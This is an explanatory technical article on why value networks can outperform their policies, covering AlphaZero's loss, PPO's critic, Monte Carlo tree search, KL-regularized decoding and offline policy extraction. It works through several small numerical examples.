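# Value networks that know more than their policies: evidence from game search and language-model decoding

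## Policies, value networks and tree search

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which programs, or agents, learn by trial and error. Rewarding an agent for a behaviour makes it more likely to repeat that behaviour, according to OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL*. Many such systems train both a policy, which gives a probability to each action open to the agent, and a value network, which estimates how well things will turn out from the agent's present situation. In several systems the two disagree, even though they learn from the same experience and often share most of their parameters. In these systems, choosing actions by the value network's estimates gives better results than following the policy. Most of the evidence comes from programs that play chess and Go and from language models that generate text.

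### States, actions and values

In a simple game, four stones lie on a table, two players take turns removing one or two of them, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The state is the number of stones left and whose turn it is. An action is removing one stone or two. The reward is zero until the game ends, then +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. The return is the sum of all rewards from now until the end, usually with a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that shrinks later rewards. Without discounting, the return in this game is the final result, +1 or −1.

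The value V(s) of a state is the expected return from following a given policy from that state. Suppose both players move at random. A player facing one stone must take it and wins, so V = +1. A player facing two stones wins by taking both and loses by taking one, so V = 0. With three stones, taking one leaves the opponent a position worth 0 and taking two leaves a position worth +1, so V is the average of 0 and −1, which is −0.5. With four stones, taking one leaves the opponent a position worth −0.5 and taking two leaves a position worth 0, so V = +0.25.

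The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. At four stones, Q is +0.5 for taking one and 0 for taking two. Stanford's *RL Basics* defines the advantage as A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average. Here the advantage is +0.25 for taking one and −0.25 for taking two.

These are the values under random play. With perfect play, the four-stone position is worth +1, because taking one stone leaves the opponent with three, and both moves from three lose. The random-play values still rank the winning move first, even though the random policy gives each move a probability of 50%. A player could therefore play the four-stone position correctly by one-step lookahead, which means looking up the value of the position each move leads to and choosing the best. One-step lookahead needs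 only V, because Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γV(s′) when action a leads with certainty to s′. In a two-player game, V(s′) takes a minus sign because the opponent moves next.

Text generation fits the same scheme. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, an action appends the next token, and the policy is the language model itself. *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) uses the prompt "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one ...", which the model has to continue in a positive tone. "Bad" and "person" are two of many thousands of possible actions. A model already trained for positive sentiment gives "bad" the highest probability, and choosing it produces a negative sentence.

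The main reward comes at the end, when a sentiment classifier scores the complete text. Training adds a small cost at every token, the KL penalty:

−β · log( p(a|s) / p_ref(a|s) )

Here p is the policy being trained and p_ref is a reference policy, usually the model before this training. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.15 for the sentiment task, so a token twice as likely under p as under p_ref receives a penalty of 0.15 × ln 2, or about 0.10. The penalty helps keep the policy from drifting far from ordinary text as it is trained to get a higher classifier score. The return from a given token onward is the final score minus all penalties still to come, with discounting if γ is below 1.

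### Why a value network is not a reward model

Reward models and value networks are easy to confuse because both take in text and output one number. Lecture slides from Western University define reward as "what is good" and value as "what is good because it predicts reward".

The reward model here, a sentiment classifier, scores the eight words of the prompt above as if they were a finished text, and gives them a low score because they are gloomy. A value network estimates the average return if a particular policy continues from those words. Switching to a policy that reliably turns dark openings into cheerful endings would raise the correct value, even though the prompt stayed the same. The value also includes the KL penalties for the tokens still to come, which the reward model leaves out.

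Liu and colleagues point out two differences between the value network and the reward model that matter for steering a text while the model is still writing it. The value network has trained on partial texts, and the reward model usually has not. The value network also fits the policy it trained with, whereas the reward model comes off the shelf or from an earlier stage of training. In practice the two are less separate than their definitions suggest, because many implementations start the value network from a copy of the reward model's parameters. This overlap doesn't arise in chess or the stone game, where the rules score only finished games.

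### The AlphaZero network and its loss

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, with no knowledge of the games beyond their rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its network as a single function with two outputs, (p, v) = f(s). The vector p holds a probability for each move, and the number v estimates the outcome of the game from position s.

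McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, describe the chess version of the network. The input is a stack of 119 boards of 8 × 8 numbers, which encode the current position, the seven before it, and details such as castling rights. This input passes through a shared body of 20 blocks in sequence, each of which outputs 16,384 numbers. The last block's output goes to two small "heads". The policy head computes probabilities for 73 kinds of move from each of the 64 squares, 4,672 in all, and the program sets the illegal ones to zero. The value head reduces the same 16,384 numbers to one, between −1 for a certain loss and +1 for a certain win. Lc0 is an open-source chess engine built on the same algorithm. According to its *Alphazero Primer*, it now has a transformer body and a value head that gives separate probabilities of a win, a draw and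 a loss. The engine converts these to a single number, in the simplest case by subtracting the loss probability from the win probability.

Sharing a body affects the policy and value heads differently. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tested this in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* on AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-only predecessor. They trained shared and separate networks on the same two million self-play games. Sharing made the policy slightly worse at predicting the moves of human professionals, but it made the value estimates more accurate and produced a much stronger player once they added search. Agreement with professionals is a doubtful measure of a policy that surpasses them, so the policy itself may not have played any worse.

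Training minimises this loss:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the final result of the game (−1, 0 or +1) for the player to move. The vector π holds the share of visits that a tree search gave to each move in that position, and θ denotes the network's parameters. The last term is weight decay, a small penalty on large parameters that guards against overfitting. AlphaGo Zero used c = 0.0001.

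In the four-stone example, suppose the network gives probability 0.4 to taking one stone and 0.6 to taking two, and v = 0.25. The search makes 800 visits, as in AlphaZero's training, and 600 of them go to taking one, so π = (0.75, 0.25). The player to move wins, so the value term is (1 − 0.25)² ≈ 0.56, and reducing it raises v. The policy term is −(0.75 ln 0.4 + 0.25 ln 0.6) ≈ 0.81. It is smallest, about 0.56, when p = π.

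AlphaZero's value head learns to predict the game's result, z, and its policy head learns to imitate the search. No term of the loss directly compares the policy output p with the value output v. The value estimate also depends on how the training games were played. AlphaZero picks its self-play moves by search, so v estimates the outcome of search-guided play, which is stronger than the policy alone. The first AlphaGo's value network instead predicted the winner of games that the policy network played against itself.

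### PPO and its critic

Language models are rarely trained this way. For years the standard method was proximal policy optimization (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI developed it for simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO also trains a policy together with a value network, called the critic.

A round of PPO starts with the current policy writing a batch of texts. For each token, the algorithm compares the return G that the text went on to earn with the value V(s) that the critic gave the text before that token. The difference, Â = G − V(s), is an estimate of the token's advantage. The policy then changes so as to maximise the average of

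min( ρ · Â, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â )

where ρ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. (That older policy is not the reference policy of the KL penalty, which stays fixed while PPO goes through many rounds.) With ε at 0.2, a common choice, the clip works as follows. If "person" turned out better than the critic's estimate, raising its probability improves the objective until the probability is 20% above its old level, and beyond that the objective stops rising. If "bad" turned out worse, lowering its probability pays only down to 20% below. Taking the minimum of the two terms keeps the full penalty in force where an update has moved a probability in the wrong direction. The limits matter a great deal. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman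 and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no clip or penalty at all.

Training minimizes a separate objective for the critic, the squared error (V(s) − G)². Implementations usually refine the advantage estimate so that it does not depend on a single noisy return. At each step they compute δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), which measures how much one token changed the estimated return, and they sum these terms with smaller weights for later tokens. This method is called generalized advantage estimation. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still describes PPO as the clipped objective plus a learned value function used to estimate advantages this way.

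The critic never selects a token. It affects the policy only through the advantages, which are computed only during training. Most engineers therefore deploy the policy alone. Liu and colleagues found that the critic is either never saved or never released, and they regard this as a waste because the critic is one of the few networks trained specifically to judge a given model's unfinished text.

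### Monte Carlo tree search

Tree search is the most common way to turn value estimates into choices. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) builds a tree whose nodes are states and whose branches are actions, with the current state at the root. Each branch stores three numbers: a prior probability P from the policy, a count N of the search's visits to it, and an average value Q. MCTS grows the tree through repeated simulations, each with four stages.

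1. Select. Starting at the root, the search goes down the tree, at each node taking the action with the highest score under the PUCT rule below, until it reaches a node it has not yet explored.
2. Expand. The search adds branches for the actions available at that node, and the policy supplies their priors P.
3. Evaluate. The value network scores the new node. If the game or the text has ended there, the search uses the actual result instead.
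4. Backup. The search carries the score back up to the root, adding one to N on every branch along the path and updating each Q to the mean of all the scores obtained below it.

Silver and colleagues merge the second and third stages, since one pass through the AlphaGo Zero network yields both the priors and the value. The PUCT rule picks the action a that maximises

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

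where N(s) is the number of visits to the node and c is a constant that sets how widely the search explores. Q comes from the value network and P from the policy. The visit counts come from the search itself. Early on, when the counts are low, the second part dominates and the search follows the policy. As visits to an action accumulate, its second part shrinks and Q decides.

The stone game shows how quickly that can happen. Suppose the policy gives probability 0.4 to taking one stone and 0.6 to taking two, the value network outputs the random-play values worked out above, and c = 1. Unvisited actions start with Q = 0, as in AlphaZero, and the root counts as visited once.

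| Simulation | Score of "take one" | Score of "take two" | Move explored | Value found for the mover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | take two | 0 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.42 | take one | +0.5 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.52 | take one | search goes deeper |

The first simulation follows the policy's favourite. By the third, a single favourable evaluation has outweighed the policy's preference for the losing move.

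After the simulations, the program chooses each action with probability proportional to N^(1/τ), where N is the action's visit count and τ is a temperature. A τ of 1 reproduces the shares of visits, and a τ near zero always selects the most visited action. AlphaGo Zero used a τ of 1 for the first 30 moves of its training games, for variety, and a τ near zero afterwards. The final choice depends on both value and prior, because a move can collect visits when either is high, and one with a tiny prior may never get the visit that would reveal its value. PPO-MCTS, Liu and colleagues' method for text, keeps this basic procedure but changes the starting values of Q and counts the KL penalties along the path.

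### Elo ratings

Researchers report the strength of game programs in Elo points. If one player's rating exceeds another's by d points, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal ratings give 0.5, a 200-point lead gives 0.76 and a 400-point lead gives 0.91. The AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero papers both print this formula with the exponential function in place of the power of ten, which would give only 0.62 for a 200-point lead. Silver and colleagues equate 200 points with a 75% chance of winning, so they must have used the power of ten.

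Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and they depend on who played whom. Programs that play mostly against their own earlier versions get inflated ratings, so the AlphaGo Zero team included games against human professionals to anchor the scale. Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws between strong chess players compress the scale, so a given number of points can represent a larger gap in skill in chess than in Go.

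AlphaGo Zero's raw network, which simply played the policy's most probable move, had an Elo rating of 3,055. That is 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui, so the Elo formula predicts that the raw network would score about 37% against that version. With five seconds of tree search per move, the same network rated 5,185. Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap means that the raw network would win about one game in 200,000 against the network with search. No match could check this figure directly, and it rests on results against opponents of intermediate strength. The gap also combines the effects of the policy's priors, the value head's evaluations and much more computation, so it does not show how much the value head contributed.

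## What it takes to show that a value network knows more

Tree search added 2,130 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's raw network, but that gain came from the policy, the value head and a lot of computation together. Crediting part of such a gain to the value head first requires a testable definition of what it means for the value head to "know more" than the policy.

### Comparing choices

Every value network implies a policy, even though it outputs a number rather than an action. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, define this policy as the greedy one, which looks one step ahead in every state and takes the action with the highest r(s, a) + γV̂(s′), where V̂ is the network's estimate.

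The value network knows more than the policy at a state if the greedy action is better than the policy's own choice, by a standard independent of both. In the stone game, perfect play can serve as the standard. With four stones left, a value network that outputs the random-play values knows more than the random policy, which picks the winning move only half the time. The result can depend on the standard, as it does with three stones. Both moves lose against perfect play, so by that standard neither the network nor the policy knows more. Against a random opponent, the value network's preference for taking one stone is an advantage, because the opponent then has an even chance of making a mistake.

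Nobody can compute perfect play in chess, so researchers judge networks against a much stronger program instead. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used the chess engine Stockfish 16 to evaluate positions from ten million human games. They measured how often a network picks Stockfish's best move and how closely its ranking of the legal moves matches Stockfish's. They also had their networks solve puzzles and play rated games.

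"The policy's own choice" is also ambiguous, because it can mean an action sampled from the policy or the policy's most probable action. Suppose a policy chooses action a with probability 0.8 and action b with probability 0.2, and the true action values are Q(a) = 0.4 and Q(b) = 0.7. Sampling from the policy yields 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.46 on average, and always taking its most probable action yields 0.4. Acting greedily on the values yields 0.7, so the value network's lead is 0.24 over sampling and 0.30 over the most probable action.

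A value network may hold more information than its policy without that information being relevant to play. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares what a policy and a critic each need to represent when an agent trains on many levels of a game. The value of a state depends on everything that may still happen in that level, whereas the best action often does not. An ideal critic therefore carries more information about which level it is in, most of it irrelevant to choosing an action. In the study's worked example, the critic's representation alone is not enough for an optimal policy.

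### The policy improvement theorem

Let π be any policy with exact values V and Q, and let π′ be the policy that always takes an action with the highest Q. The policy improvement theorem states that the expected return of π′ is at least as high as that of π from every state. The proof has four steps.

1. V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions, weighted by π's probabilities. An average cannot exceed its largest item, so V(s) ≤ Q(s, π′(s)). In the example, 0.46 ≤ 0.7.
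2. Q(s, π′(s)) is the expected return from taking one greedy action and then going back to π. One greedy action followed by π is therefore at least as good as π throughout.
3. The same inequality holds at the next state, s′. Two greedy actions followed by π are at least as good as one.
4. Repeating the argument pushes the return to π further and further into the future. Once the game has ended, or discounting has shrunk the remainder to nothing, only the return of π′ is left.

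If π′ is no better than the original policy from any state, then V(s) already equals the highest Q(s, a) in every state. With discounting, or in games that always end, only an optimal policy has that property. Playing greedily on the exact values of a suboptimal policy therefore does better than that policy from at least one state.

The proof treats everything outside the agent as fixed, including any opponent. In the stone game, a player who switches from random to greedy play against a random opponent raises the value of the four-stone position from 0.25 to 1 and the three-stone position from −0.5 to 0. If both players switch, the value of the three-stone position falls to −1 because the opponent no longer makes mistakes. This limits how the theorem applies to self-play, where the opponent improves along with the agent.

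A gap between the two networks is therefore normal wherever the policy is not yet optimal. The random-play values only record how random games turn out, yet they are enough to beat random play. AlphaZero's value head should have a larger lead over its policy, because it estimates the results of search-guided play. If those estimates were exact, always choosing the move with the best estimate would do at least as well as the searching program against an opponent that plays as in the training games.

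### When the values are wrong

No trained value network is exact. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that lookahead is guaranteed to bring improvement if it uses the true values of some policy, but not if it uses an arbitrary estimate.

How much can go wrong depends on the size of the errors. Suppose V̂ is never off by more than ε from the true values of the current policy. One-step lookahead then misjudges each action by at most γε. If it overrates a bad action and underrates a good one, it can choose an action up to 2γε worse than the best. The same loss can recur at every later step, discounted each time, so the total is at most

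2γε + γ · 2γε + γ² · 2γε + … = 2γε / (1 − γ)

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, state that the greedy policy can be worse than the current policy by at most this amount. Singh and Yee proved a version that limits how far the greedy policy falls short of optimal play, where ε is the largest error against the values of optimal play. The difference matters for critics like PPO's, which learn the values of the current policy. Even if they learn those values perfectly, they may be far from the optimal ones.

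The guarantee is weak for long tasks. With ε = 0.05, the possible loss is 0.9 at γ = 0.9 and 9.9 at γ = 0.99. In a game scored from −1 to +1, no policy can lose more than 2, so a limit of 9.9 is uninformative. Without discounting, the formula is infinite, although the same reasoning gives a limit of 2ε per decision, or 4 over 40 moves. For chess or a page of text, then, we can only find out whether a given value network's choices beat the policy's by measuring them.

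The bound also describes the worst case. In the stone game, the random-play values differ from the values of perfect play by as much as 1, yet greedy play on them never makes a mistake. Errors do no harm if they raise every option equally or are too small to change the order. In the example with actions a and b, the two values are 0.3 apart, so the greedy choice is certain to be right if each estimate is off by less than 0.15. Larger errors can make play worse than sampling the policy. If they raise the estimate for a and lower the one for b, the greedy choice switches to a and earns 0.4, while sampling earns 0.46.

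Nobody can compute ε directly either, because that would require the true values. Singh and Yee instead use δ, the largest change in any state's value when it is recomputed by one-step lookahead, and the lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* restate this method. The error against the optimal values is at most δ / (1 − γ), and the greedy policy's loss is at most 2γδ / (1 − γ)². The extra division by 1 − γ makes this guarantee even looser than the one based on ε. In AlphaZero, the errors that matter include those at positions the search visits but no game reaches. Trudeau and Bowling (2023) say in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* that the program improves only if its estimates at those positions are accurate.

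A value network may choose better than the policy in most states and worse in some. Kakade and Langford also define a "policy advantage", which is the advantage of the new policy's choices averaged across the states that the old policy visits. In a problem with a single state like the example, it would be 0.7 − 0.46 = 0.24. If the policy advantage is positive, following the new policy with a small enough probability α, and the old one otherwise, is guaranteed to help. A complete switch may not help, because the new policy may lead into states that the old one seldom visited. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and a policy advantage of 0.24 on their normalised scale, the recommended α is 0.006 and the guaranteed gain is 0.0072. The proven gains are much smaller than those that experimenters report from switching completely.

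### Why lookahead beats the trained policy

Bertsekas (2024) observes in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* that AlphaZero never plays the moves of its extensively trained policy directly, because approximation errors make that policy too inaccurate. Instead, the program uses lookahead to improve on the policy at every move, and the network's approximations do not degrade the improvement step itself. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the 1990s, gained in the same way from looking one or two moves ahead.

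Bertsekas explains the size of the gain with Newton's method, a standard way of solving equations. He applies it to Bellman's equation, V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γV(s′)], whose solution is the value of optimal play. Newton's method replaces a curved equation with its tangent at the current guess and solves the tangent equation. For Bellman's equation, taking the tangent means fixing the actions that look best under the current guess, and the solution is the true value of the greedy policy, which takes those actions. Near the right answer, each Newton step roughly squares the error, so a moderately good estimate yields a very good policy.

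For example, in a one-dimensional control problem of the kind Bertsekas uses, a controller moves an object from position x to x + u. Each step adds a penalty of x² + u², and the aim is to minimize the total. The optimal total is about 1.618x². If the controller looks one step ahead using a value estimate of 3x², which is 85% too high, its true total penalty is 1.667x², only 3% above the optimum. With an estimate of 2x², which is 24% too high, the excess is 0.4%. Improvement is less smooth in chess and text because choices there are discrete, so an error affects the choice only if it changes which action ranks highest.

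Longer lookahead also helps because each extra step refines the value estimate before the final choice. With discounting and finitely many states and actions, a long enough lookahead finds an optimal action however bad the original estimate was. Bertsekas concludes that off-line training is secondary and that AlphaZero's strength comes mainly from long lookahead. If so, the fact that AlphaZero's search outperforms its policy is poor evidence about the value head. But Bertsekas presents this ranking as what people in the field believe and does not report an experiment that separates the two contributions. One-step lookahead is the cleaner test because it leaves search little room to make up for a poor value estimate.

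### Policies that hold back by design

In language models, a policy and a value network can disagree even though neither has made a mistake. Under a KL penalty, a policy that has learned its objective perfectly will still give some probability to actions with lower values. For a single choice, the objective is

(average of Q under π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log(π / π_ref) under π. The policy that maximises it is

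π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, gives a short proof. Substituting the formula for π* into the objective turns it into β log Z(s) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first part does not depend on π, and the second is zero when π = π* and negative otherwise.

If the reference policy is the one from the example, which assigns probability 0.8 to a and 0.2 to b, the formula multiplies the odds of b by exp(0.3/β).

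| β | Probability of b | Average reward | Objective at the optimum | Objective if always taking b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | −0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

At β = 1, the best possible policy still picks option a three times out of four. A value network that always picks option b will earn more reward, but only by ignoring a penalty that the policy correctly includes.

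Guiding a finished policy by its values can therefore resemble training it again with a weaker penalty. Multiplying by exp(Q/β) twice, with the same Q, gives the same policy as multiplying once with β halved. An experiment can control for this by comparing methods at the same distance from the reference policy. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) does this by plotting reward against KL divergence for each method. Best-of-n belongs on the same plot because it also shifts the distribution. Keeping the best of 50 samples shifts it by a KL divergence of at most ln 50 − 49/50, or about 2.9.

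For whole texts, the choice of Q in the formula also matters. Mudgal and colleagues use the value of letting the reference model finish the text, as does *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (2024). This is optimal if only the next token's penalty counts, but generally not for the whole text, because later tokens will also change and incur penalties. Zhang shows that the whole-text optimum requires values that already account for those later changes and penalties. PPO's critic matches neither definition exactly, since it estimates the current policy's return, including that policy's penalties.

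### Rival explanations and their controls

When a value-guided system beats its policy at equal KL divergence, the gain may not come from better judgment in the value network. The most obvious alternative explanation is extra computation. One-step lookahead in chess evaluates about 30 positions per move, while the policy needs one pass through the network. Liu and colleagues estimate that PPO-MCTS with S simulations per token takes about 2S times as long as ordinary sampling, or 100 times as long at their setting of S = 50.

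The control is to give the policy the same amount of computation, for example through best-of-n sampling. Liu and colleagues ran this comparison with n = 50, but the value network chose the best sample, so the comparison tests the tree search more than the value network. They also ran a better test of the network, in which they kept the search and replaced the value network with the reward model. Equal computation is also hard to define. Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish either 50 milliseconds for each legal move or 1.5 seconds for the whole position, which is roughly the same total, but the second setup was 224 Elo points stronger in their tournament.

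Lookahead also gives the value network the positions after each move, which the policy never receives. If one of the moves is checkmate, the rules of chess determine the outcome and no value estimate is needed. An action-value network lacks this advantage because it estimates Q directly from the current position and a candidate move, without a simulator to produce the next position. Ruoss and colleagues trained an action-value network, a state-value network and a policy that imitates Stockfish's moves, which makes it possible to measure the effect of access to the next position.

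The issue hardly arises in plain text generation, because the next state is just the text with one more token, which the policy could also process. But when a language model calls an outside tool, looking ahead requires running the tool or predicting its output, unless the text so far determines that output.

The value network may also have learned from reward information that the policy never received. In Mudgal and colleagues' method, the language model stays frozen while a separate network learns to predict a reward. An improvement over the frozen model shows that the reward was informative, but any policy would seem to know less than a network trained on a goal that the policy wasn't trained on. The fair comparison is with a policy trained on the same reward, and Mudgal and colleagues include several, including one trained with PPO.

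Labels from the same source can still favour one network by giving it more training data. Ruoss and colleagues' largest dataset has 15.3 billion action values, one for every legal move in each position, but only about 530 million best moves for a policy to imitate. So they also trained all three kinds of network on equal amounts of data, and found that the difference in quantity largely explained the action-value network's lead. AlphaZero and PPO come closer to a fair comparison because each trains its policy and value network on the same games or texts.

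Finally, the score used for evaluation may be the training reward itself. Choosing text by a value network's estimates should raise that score even where the reward model is mistaken, so the text may get no better. The control is a judge that took no part in training, which is why Liu and colleagues also asked people to compare the outputs. Games mostly don't have this problem, because winning is both the reward and the goal. But Ruoss and colleagues trained their networks on Stockfish's evaluations, so the networks' agreement with Stockfish's best move is a less independent measure than their results against human players.

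## Why a policy can lag behind its value network

The random policy in the stone game lags behind its values because nobody trained it on them. A policy trained on its values can still lag behind them because of particular steps in its training.

### Separate losses

AlphaZero's loss trains v to predict the result of the game and p to match the search's visit shares. Suppose a round of training on the stone game lowers the network's estimate for three stones from −0.2 to −0.8. One-step lookahead from four stones uses the better estimate immediately, and its value for taking one stone rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The policy output for four stones doesn't change, except through the shared body, until the program reaches four stones again, searches the position, gives more visits to taking one, and trains p on the new shares.

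Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, attribute contradictions between AlphaZero's policy and value outputs to this loss, because it has no term for agreement between the two. They studied tic-tac-toe, a 4 × 4 version of it and Connect Four, which all have known solutions. To measure misalignment, they converted the value v of each position one move ahead into a move probability proportional to exp(v), then took the KL divergence of the search's move probabilities from these. To reduce it, they chose some training moves by search and others using the value-based probabilities. Together with extra training on rotated, mirrored and colour-swapped positions, this cut misalignment by up to 76%.

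The measure overstates the conflict. If one move wins (+1) and four lose (−1), the value-based probabilities give the winning move only 65%. A search that correctly puts all its visits on that move has a divergence of 0.43 from those probabilities, although both would choose the same move. A high divergence also does not show which output is wrong, and in the example that Grupen and colleagues print, the value is wrong.

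### The limits on PPO's updates

PPO is designed to limit how far each round of updates moves the policy toward what the critic's estimates imply. Suppose the best next token has a probability of 1%. With the clipping parameter ε set to 0.2, the objective stops rewarding an increase once the probability has grown by 20% in a round, so the token needs about 22 rounds to pass 50%. This count is approximate because updates aimed at other tokens can carry the probability past the limit. PPO also computes advantages only for tokens that the policy sampled, and at a probability of 1%, this token is sampled about once in a hundred tries. The basic algorithm does not clip the critic's squared-error loss.

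The KL penalty leaves a gap that more training will not close, because even the best policy under the penalty keeps some probability on worse actions. Early stopping can widen the gap. Some implementations stop updating on a batch once the policy has moved a set distance from the one that generated it. Engineers may also end the run before the reward levels off, because a policy trained too long on a reward model starts to exploit the model's mistakes. The critic stops learning then too, but its last estimates may still point to an improvement that the policy has not made.

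### One pass against many

AlphaZero's policy head has to reproduce, in a single pass through 20 blocks, the result of a search that ran 800 simulations. In that pass, it has to estimate the consequences of every move and compare them. One-step lookahead is easier because it only has to compare the values of positions in which the move has already been made.

A larger network or longer training should let the policy reproduce more of the search. But the search gets stronger as the network improves, so what the policy has to learn keeps changing. The values in AlphaZero and PPO also change while the policy learns from them, which makes it hard to tell how much of the lag comes from the policy itself. An experiment that keeps the values fixed can measure this.

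### Three policies from the same values

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, ran that experiment on simulated robots. They used offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and cannot try anything new. They first trained a value function without a policy, then trained policies from it by several methods, a step called policy extraction. Every method used the same value function, so differences between the resulting policies come from the extraction. They did 15,488 runs in eight environments, including a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot in a maze and a robot arm in a kitchen, and varied the amount of data for the value function and for the policy separately.

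The experiments used two of three value-learning methods in each environment. SARSA estimates the returns of whatever policy collected the data, much as PPO's critic estimates those of the current policy. IQL (implicit Q-learning) is designed to estimate the values of optimal play using only recorded actions. CRL (contrastive reinforcement learning), which is for tasks with a goal, estimates how likely an action is to lead to that goal.

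Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) copies the recorded actions but gives the better ones more weight. It maximises the average over the data of

exp( α · (Q(s, a) − V(s)) ) · log π(a|s)

DDPG+BC, which combines the deep deterministic policy gradient with behavioural cloning, maximises the average of

Q(s, μ(s)) + α · log π(a|s)

where μ(s) is the policy's mean action. The Q term pushes that action towards higher value, and the other term keeps it near the recorded ones. The two methods use α in opposite ways: AWR becomes plain copying at α = 0, and DDPG+BC approaches plain copying as α grows very large.

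SfBC trains a plain copy of the recorded behaviour. At each decision it samples N actions from the copy and takes the best by value:

π(s) = argmax of Q(s, a) over a₁, …, a_N

This is best-of-n for single actions. Of these methods, only SfBC uses the value function to choose the action while the robot is running. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) describes versions of DDPG+BC and SfBC as the standard techniques.

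Some of the scores, averaged over all amounts of data, were as follows.

| Environment and value learner | AWR | DDPG+BC | SfBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| exorl-walker, IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| exorl-walker, SARSA | 94 | 193 | 125 |
| gc-antmaze-large, IQL | 51 | 58 | 58 |
| gc-antmaze-large, CRL | 37 | 58 | 51 |
| antmaze-large, IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| antmaze-large, SARSA | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gc-roboverse, IQL | 23 | 20 | 14 |

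On exorl-walker, changing the extraction method moves the score by up to 99 points, while changing the value learner moves it by at most 15. The data come from an agent that explored without reward, so a method that copies has little good behaviour to copy. In the goal-reaching maze gc-antmaze-large, policies extracted from CRL's values score 14 points lower than those from IQL's with AWR, but the same with DDPG+BC. Park and colleagues point out antmaze-large as the exception. Rewards there are rare and distant, and no extraction method gets a good policy from the SARSA values.

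DDPG+BC roughly matched or beat AWR in 15 of the 16 combinations of environment and value learner. SfBC, which chooses among samples by value, beat the AWR policy in nine combinations, tied in one and lost in six. Against DDPG+BC, it won once, tied twice and lost 13 times. So the same value function can look far ahead of its policy or slightly behind it, depending on how the policy was trained.

### What weighted cloning wastes

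Suppose the data contain two actions for some state, such as motor settings of −0.5 and 0.5, and Q(a) = −(a − 0.8)², so the best action is 0.8. Park and colleagues gave their AWR and DDPG+BC policies a fixed spread, so the policies learn only the mean. AWR's mean is a weighted average of the recorded actions. With α = 1, 0.5 gets about five times the weight of −0.5, and the mean is 0.33. A larger α brings the mean closer to 0.5, but never beyond it. DDPG+BC follows the slope of Q, so its mean can leave the recorded range. That mean is 0.53 with α = 1 and 0.76 with α = 0.1.

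With a large α, AWR also effectively trains the policy on only a handful of examples, because a recorded action with a weight of e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a weight of e². On the smallest gc-antmaze-large dataset, AWR overfitted severely at α = 3.

AWR's weights are always positive, so it never directly lowers the probability of a bad action. It relies on better actions in the same state to take probability away from the bad one. With continuous states, nearly every recorded state is unique and has only one recorded action. A large enough network can then memorise every action, good or bad, regardless of their weights. PPO avoids this problem because a negative advantage lowers an action's probability.

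The effect of extra data on scores fits this account. In gc-antmaze-large, AWR improved mainly with more policy data at every α that Park and colleagues tried, which suggests it made limited use of the value function. DDPG+BC did the same at large α, but at small α it improved mainly with better values. At α = 1, DDPG+BC did well across the whole range, even with the smallest dataset.

### States the policy rarely saw

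A robot that makes a small mistake early can end up in a state that its training data did not cover. To see how much this matters, Park and colleagues let offline-trained agents continue learning from fresh attempts at six tasks. They tracked the squared distance between each agent's actions and an expert's in three sets of states: those in the training data, those in held-out data, and those the agent reached by itself. In many tasks, only the distance in the states the agent reached by itself shrank, and it predicted performance best.

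Park and colleagues conclude that current methods may already learn about as good a policy as they can on familiar states. But these agents used AWR, so their actions on familiar states may have stayed the same because AWR extracted the policy poorly. Distance from an expert's actions is also only a proxy for policy quality, since several quite different actions can be equally good.

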